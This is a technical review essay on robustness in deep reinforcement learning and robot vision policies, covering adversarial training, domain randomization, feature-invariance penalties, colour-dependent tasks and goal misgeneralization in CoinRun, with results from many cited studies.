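Agents trained to resist attacks can do worse than ordinary ones when the picture gets brighter. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested Atari agents trained with two adversarial methods, one of them proposed by Zhang and colleagues. Over a range of brightness shifts, these agents lost almost their entire score, while ordinary agents were hardly affected. The ordinary agents also did better over a wide range of changes in contrast, rotation and compression.

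In the game *BankHeist*, blur reduced the score of the agent trained by Zhang and colleagues' method by only 0.3%, but it reduced the scores of the other adversarially trained agent and the ordinary agent by 98% each. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training leaves agents exposed to changes in brightness and contrast because those changes alter the coarse content of the image, while attacks mainly add fine patterns.

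Image classifiers had shown a similar pattern. In *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021), adversarial training did not generalise to unfamiliar natural changes when the categories looked much alike, although it helped somewhat with broader categories. Training on images with altered saturation or blur generalised better, both to other natural changes and to adversarial attacks.

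More recently, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) applied worst-case training to the vision-language-action models that control robots. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, they attacked these models with a patterned patch placed in view of the camera, then defended against the attack by training the image encoder to produce similar features for clean and attacked images. This defence is close to the feature penalty, except that an adversary designs the attacked image to make the features differ as much as possible.

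*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) tested printed patches of this kind on a real robot arm, with 100 trials for each task and condition. The patches cut the average success rate on four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%. Reusing defensive updates learned on two other tasks raised it by 25.5 percentage points, to about 46%. This is a considerable practical gain, but the comparison measures only resistance to patches, which cover a small part of the image. A change in lighting affects the whole image, and Korkmaz's results are a reason not to assume that a policy robust to patches is also robust to lighting changes, or the reverse.

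Even among natural changes, robustness to one kind often doesn't carry over to another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that control a simulated robot hand. The losses of PIE-G, the agent with a pretrained image network, grew only modestly as changes in colour and background video became harder, but grew sharply as the camera moved further from its original position.

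## When does the learned invariance fail or do harm?

The feature penalty did well on the cart-pole only when the test colours came from the randomization range. When Slaoui and colleagues tested greys from white (1) to black (0), the regularized and randomized agents both did poorly on greys darker than 0.5, the limit of the larger randomization range.

This is a little surprising, because red and blue took every value from 0 to 1 in training, and only green was restricted, never going below 0.5. If the features depended on a weighted sum of the three colour values, the penalty would have pushed all three weights to zero, and the agent would have ignored every colour. But a nonlinear unit could compute max(0, 0.5 − g), where g is the green value. This gives 0 for every colour in the training range, so the penalty never acts on it, but it gives 0.5 on a black background.

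### Steady features on unseen colours

A second experiment by Slaoui and colleagues looks more encouraging. They trained new agents on only very dark and very light colours, with all three colour values below 0.2 or all three above 0.8. They then let each agent play on backgrounds from black to white and plotted its features with t-SNE. The regularized agent's features varied much less between backgrounds than the randomized agent's, including on greys that neither had seen. The researchers concluded that the regularized agent is more robust to such shifts.

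The plots don't contradict the grey test. The unseen greys here lay between two groups of training colours, whereas the dark greys in the first test lay outside the range. The researchers also gave no scores for these agents on the unseen greys, and steady features alone don't show that the actions are good. The features might be steady because they no longer vary with the pole either, and even a small change in them can flip the action if the head is sensitive to it.

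Slaoui and colleagues advise making the range as large as possible and including the conditions the agent will meet. On the cart-pole, the regularized agent learned equally fast with both ranges, but in harder games variety can slow learning. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on *Heist*, a maze game from the Procgen set. An agent trained with PPO on 15 backgrounds scored 6.53 on them, while one that trained on a single background and learned to ignore colour changes only afterwards scored 8.15 on the same 15.

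A wide range of image changes also has to include the right kinds of change. SODA, for example, did much better on video backgrounds when trained with overlaid photographs than with random convolutions. Even a clear gain from altered images may have little to do with colour. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) reports that altering the training images of robot policies raised success by an average of 10 percentage points (90% credible interval 6.8 to 13.1), but cautions that this doesn't establish better generalization to new colours.

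The more serious cost of a wide range is that it may include a change that matters.

### When colour tells the agent what to do

Suppose an agent sees a red or a green light, each half the time, and must go left on red and right on green. A policy that ignores colour goes right with the same probability p on both colours. It is correct with probability 1 − p on red and p on green, which averages to one half whatever p is. If the light were red 80% of the time, the agent could be correct 80% of the time by always going left, but it would get every green light wrong.

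If someone includes red and green in the randomization range by mistake, the feature penalty pushes the agent towards such a policy. How hard does it push? Let one feature be −m on red and m on green, let the head multiply it by W, and let the correct outputs be −1 and 1. If the randomization always swaps the colours, the loss is:

L = (1 − Wm)² + 4λm²

The agent can still behave perfectly with a loss close to zero, because m can shrink while W grows (the rescaling loophole), but the penalty slows learning. When W and m both start near zero, gradient descent makes them grow at a rate proportional to √(16λ² + 4) − 4λ. This expression equals 2 without the penalty and about 0.05 with λ = 10, so the agent starts to learn what the colour means about 40 times more slowly, and may never learn it if training is limited.

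Domain randomization would be worse when a light's colour indicates which way to go. If the agent also acts on randomly recoloured lights, their colour no longer predicts the right direction, and the reward gives the agent no reason to use it. In the scheme of Slaoui and colleagues, the reward still comes from acting on the original colours, so it discourages the agent from ignoring them.

Robots can fail in much the same way. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained a vision-language-action model from demonstrations to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. The balls differed only in colour. The robot succeeded in 78.8% of trials when trained without altered images, but in at most 48.8% when trained with images whose hue, brightness and other properties varied widely. Choosing a ball at random and never dropping it would give a similar success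 rate of 50%, although some of the robot's failures may have been failed grasps rather than choices of the wrong ball.

The simulated tests had not revealed this. On one set of tasks, the worst spotlight the researchers could find cut success from 81.2% to zero for the ordinary model, but only from 79.4% to 78.8% for the model trained on altered images. A robustness test like this can't detect that a model has stopped using colour unless some of its tasks require colour.

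To address this, Watanabe and colleagues kept the hue fixed and varied only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The robot then picked the right ball in 95.0% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. This is good evidence for choosing the range of variation carefully, but doing so required knowing that hue was the property that mattered.

Image networks trained with stronger colour changes also have less information about colour in their features. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) measured this directly by estimating how much the features revealed about the distribution of colours in an image.

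Ko and Ok avoided recolouring Procgen games in which they thought the colours of objects were important, apparently including *Chaser*, but one of their experiments did recolour it. DrAC, which penalises output differences during training, scored 3.97 in *Chaser* with cropped images and 0.16 with both cropping and recolouring, compared with 5.63 for ordinary PPO. Much of the damage seems to come from the penalty interfering with learning, rather than from missing colour information. DrAC's score also fell in *Heist*, which Ko and Ok considered safe to recolour, from 7.58 to 3.53, and a gentler method, described below, scored 5.69 in *Chaser* with the same two alterations.

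In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) proposed using behaviour to learn which differences matter. Their measure treats two observations as similar if the best actions are similar, both now and in the states that follow. It resembles bisimulation, but compares actions instead of rewards. A red traffic light is therefore far from a green one, but close to the same red light against a different background.

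The similarity measure was tested on a game in which a block has to jump over a grey obstacle at exactly the right moment. After training on 18 combinations of obstacle position and floor height, agents with random convolutions alone solved 50.7% of the unseen combinations, and agents that also used the similarity measure solved 87.0%. The measure's weakness is circularity, since it needs a good policy for every training environment to identify which observations are alike. That requirement is realistic when each training environment is easy by itself, but much less so when the agent can't yet do the task.

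### CoinRun's velocity boxes

Lee and colleagues' experiments include a case where colour matters. A CoinRun agent has to know how fast it is moving, and a single frame doesn't show this. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tried several remedies and found that agents learned fastest when the game painted two small squares in the top left corner of the image. According to *Understanding RL Vision*, the left square is black when the character moves left at full speed and white when it moves right at full speed. The right square does the same for falling and rising.

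Lee and colleagues used these squares so that their network wouldn't need a memory. They describe applying the random convolution to the whole observation and mention no exception for the squares. If the squares are included, the convolution scrambles the speed reading. Inside a grey square, it multiplies the shade by the sum of its weights. Suppose that sum is 0.4 for one colour channel. Standing still (0.5) becomes 0.2, and full speed to the right (1) becomes 0.4. If the next convolution has a sum of 0.8, standing still becomes 0.4, so the same value in the image now means two different speeds.

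The information isn't entirely lost. The convolution treats the whole image alike, so an agent could in principle compare the square with a familiar object elsewhere on the screen. In addition, a tenth of the training images were unaltered. The scrambling can't have done much harm on familiar levels, where Lee and colleagues' agents reached the coin in 99.6% of attempts after training on 500 levels. They might have done better on new levels if the squares had been left alone, which would be easy to test.

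In an appendix, Lee and colleagues concede that their method would fail if an agent had to collect some objects and avoid others that differed only in colour. They then tried a CoinRun level with a good gold coin and a bad silver one, and the method worked. This is a weak test because the layout never changed, so the agent could, as they acknowledge, learn which coin to take from its position.

Their other example, a puzzle where each key opens the door of the same colour, is more convincing in principle. A random convolution changes the key and the door in the same way, so they still match. Random convolutions therefore do little harm to tasks that require comparing colours, but they do harm tasks that require recognising a particular colour. For extreme cases, the researchers suggest leaving more of the training images unaltered.

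They also tried a version of the idea for changed dynamics. The agents received positions and speeds instead of images, and training multiplied each number by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. These agents coped better than ordinary ones when the force on the cart, or the length or mass of the pole, was well outside the values used in training. A one-legged hopper trained this way also did better than an ordinary one with heavier bodies. These results are averages over three runs.

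This result is useful, but this kind of robustness differs from ignoring a background. The size of a pole's angle is relevant, and the agent has only learned not to rely on its exact value. For a controller that pushes in proportion to its readings, readings that are 20% too large have the same effect as a motor that is 20% too strong. The agent tolerates a range of dynamics with one behaviour, but a much heavier pole may need a different one.

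### Collapse towards a constant

Only the reward loss stops a network from bringing the penalty to zero by giving every image the same features. If one state is worth 60 and another 20, a network that can't distinguish them can do no better than predict 40 for both, which leaves a squared error of 400 on each. The reward loss discourages identical features only weakly until the agent has earned some reward.

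Slaoui and colleagues saw no sign of collapse. Changing λ affected how well their cart-pole agents generalized but not how well they did on the white background, and their racing agents drove at least as well with λ = 50 as without the penalty.

Ko and Ok trained agents on six games with PPO, then dropped the reward loss and minimised only the difference between the outputs for plain and cropped images. These agents did much worse than agents trained with a safer loss. For the safer loss, the program saves the network's outputs for plain images, then trains the network to reproduce them on both the plain and the altered images. A network that gave the same output for every image would minimise the difference between outputs, but it would have a high loss under the safer method because the saved outputs differ from state to state.

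They also tested a deliberately wrong alteration, replacing the whole image with black. The feature penalty would then compare every state with the same fixed features. The average squared distance to a fixed point is smallest at the mean, where it equals the variance, so the penalty would be at least the variance of the features across all states. Reducing it would mean making the states indistinguishable.

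Ko and Ok's methods compare outputs instead of features, but the pressure is similar. The training scores with black images were:

| Method | *Heist* | *Chaser* |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no alteration | 9.2 | 5.63 |
| DrAC | 7.35 | 1.49 |
| Saved outputs, during training | 6.72 | 5.43 |
| Saved outputs, after training | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Alteration chosen by return | 8.84 | 6.74 |

The reward loss, L_RL, protected fairly well against the bad alteration in *Heist*, but DrAC lost almost three quarters of its score in *Chaser*, so the amount of protection evidently depends on the game. Using saved outputs after training did limited damage in both games.

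In the last row, the program could choose between black images, recolouring, cropping and no alteration. It kept trying each option and increasingly used the ones followed by higher returns. This is a simple way to learn from reward which changes are harmless, but it needs the option of altering nothing. It can also miss useful alterations, because the agent may still need one that lowers the return during training to cope with a new environment.

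For that reason, Ko and Ok recommend postponing such alterations until the agent has learned the task. They compared methods on seven games, training with one background and testing on others, with random convolutions as the alteration. With ordinary PPO's score set to 1, training with saved outputs at the end scored 2.11, DrAC scored 1.86, and Lee and colleagues' method scored only 1.08, far less than one would expect from its success in their own CoinRun experiments. The games and training levels differed, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it is a reason not to assume that the earlier result carries over to other games.

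Checking for collapse takes little computation. The check divides the average squared distance between the features of different renderings of the same state by the variance of the features across states. If both quantities shrink in proportion, the network is only making its features smaller, or losing information about the task. If the ratio falls, the network is learning to ignore the background relative to everything else.

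### Excessive invariance in classifiers

Research on image classifiers had raised the same concern before anyone proposed the feature penalty. Most work on adversarial examples looked for changes that fool a network but that a person would hardly notice. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) instead looked for changes that a person would consider decisive but that the network ignores. For almost any image in two standard collections, they could change the content that defined its category without changing the network's hidden activations. They blamed the usual training loss, which does not push a network to use more evidence than it needs to separate the training categories.

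*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) then reported that training against small changes can make this worse. Such training requires the same answer for every image within a certain distance of the original, so if one of those images really belongs to another category, the network learns to give it the wrong answer. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues developed this into a general trade-off in which, without the right measure of distance, protecting a classifier against one kind of error exposes it to the other.

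The feature penalty avoids part of this problem because it compares only chosen renderings, but the problem remains whenever those renderings include a relevant change, as with the red and blue balls. Newer robot research tests for or trains against both errors: reacting to irrelevant changes and ignoring relevant ones. Watanabe and colleagues ran tasks that needed colour and tasks that didn't, and *What to Ignore, What to React* rewards a different response when a change calls for one.

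### The wrong goal on every background

An agent that ignores every background perfectly can still pursue the wrong goal, even when the range of visual changes is wide enough and includes none that matter to the task.

The standard CoinRun levels always have the coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running right had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

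A feature penalty over backgrounds can't separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of running right, because an agent can run right against a blue desert or the Milky Way. Proposition 1 doesn't cover this failure either, because it compares renderings of the same state with the same rewards, and moving the coin changes where the reward is. Lee and colleagues' agents reached the coin on 78.1% of attempts with unfamiliar backgrounds, but the coin was still at the right-hand end, so they could have reached it by navigating right without looking for it.

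Success rates can hide the problem even when the coin moves, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected 59.13% of the moved coins and a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the part of the network that estimates the return. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although its estimate of the return was highest just before the wall. The policy and the return estimate therefore relied on different substitutes for the coin, so making both invariant to the background wouldn't remove this mismatch.

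Colour invariance can sometimes affect which goal an agent pursues, as another of their experiments suggests. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Penalising feature differences between lines of different colours would presumably have shifted it towards shape. Whether that is an improvement depends on which goal the designer intended, which neither the reward nor the images specified.

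Learned masks, such as the one Yuan and colleagues used, don't help here. A policy that runs to the right and ignores the coin isn't sensitive to the coin's pixels, so the mask might treat the coin as background.

The remedy with the best evidence is to vary the goal during training. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Other tasks may need more variation. In a maze where the target was a piece of cheese that had always been in the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until training had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

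This remedy requires someone to notice the coincidence beforehand. *CoinRun* describes an agent that instead kept learning in the new levels without any reward there. It turned back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

Langosco and colleagues think a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to reach much worse states. Background invariance makes an agent capable in more places, so a wrong goal can also do damage in more places.
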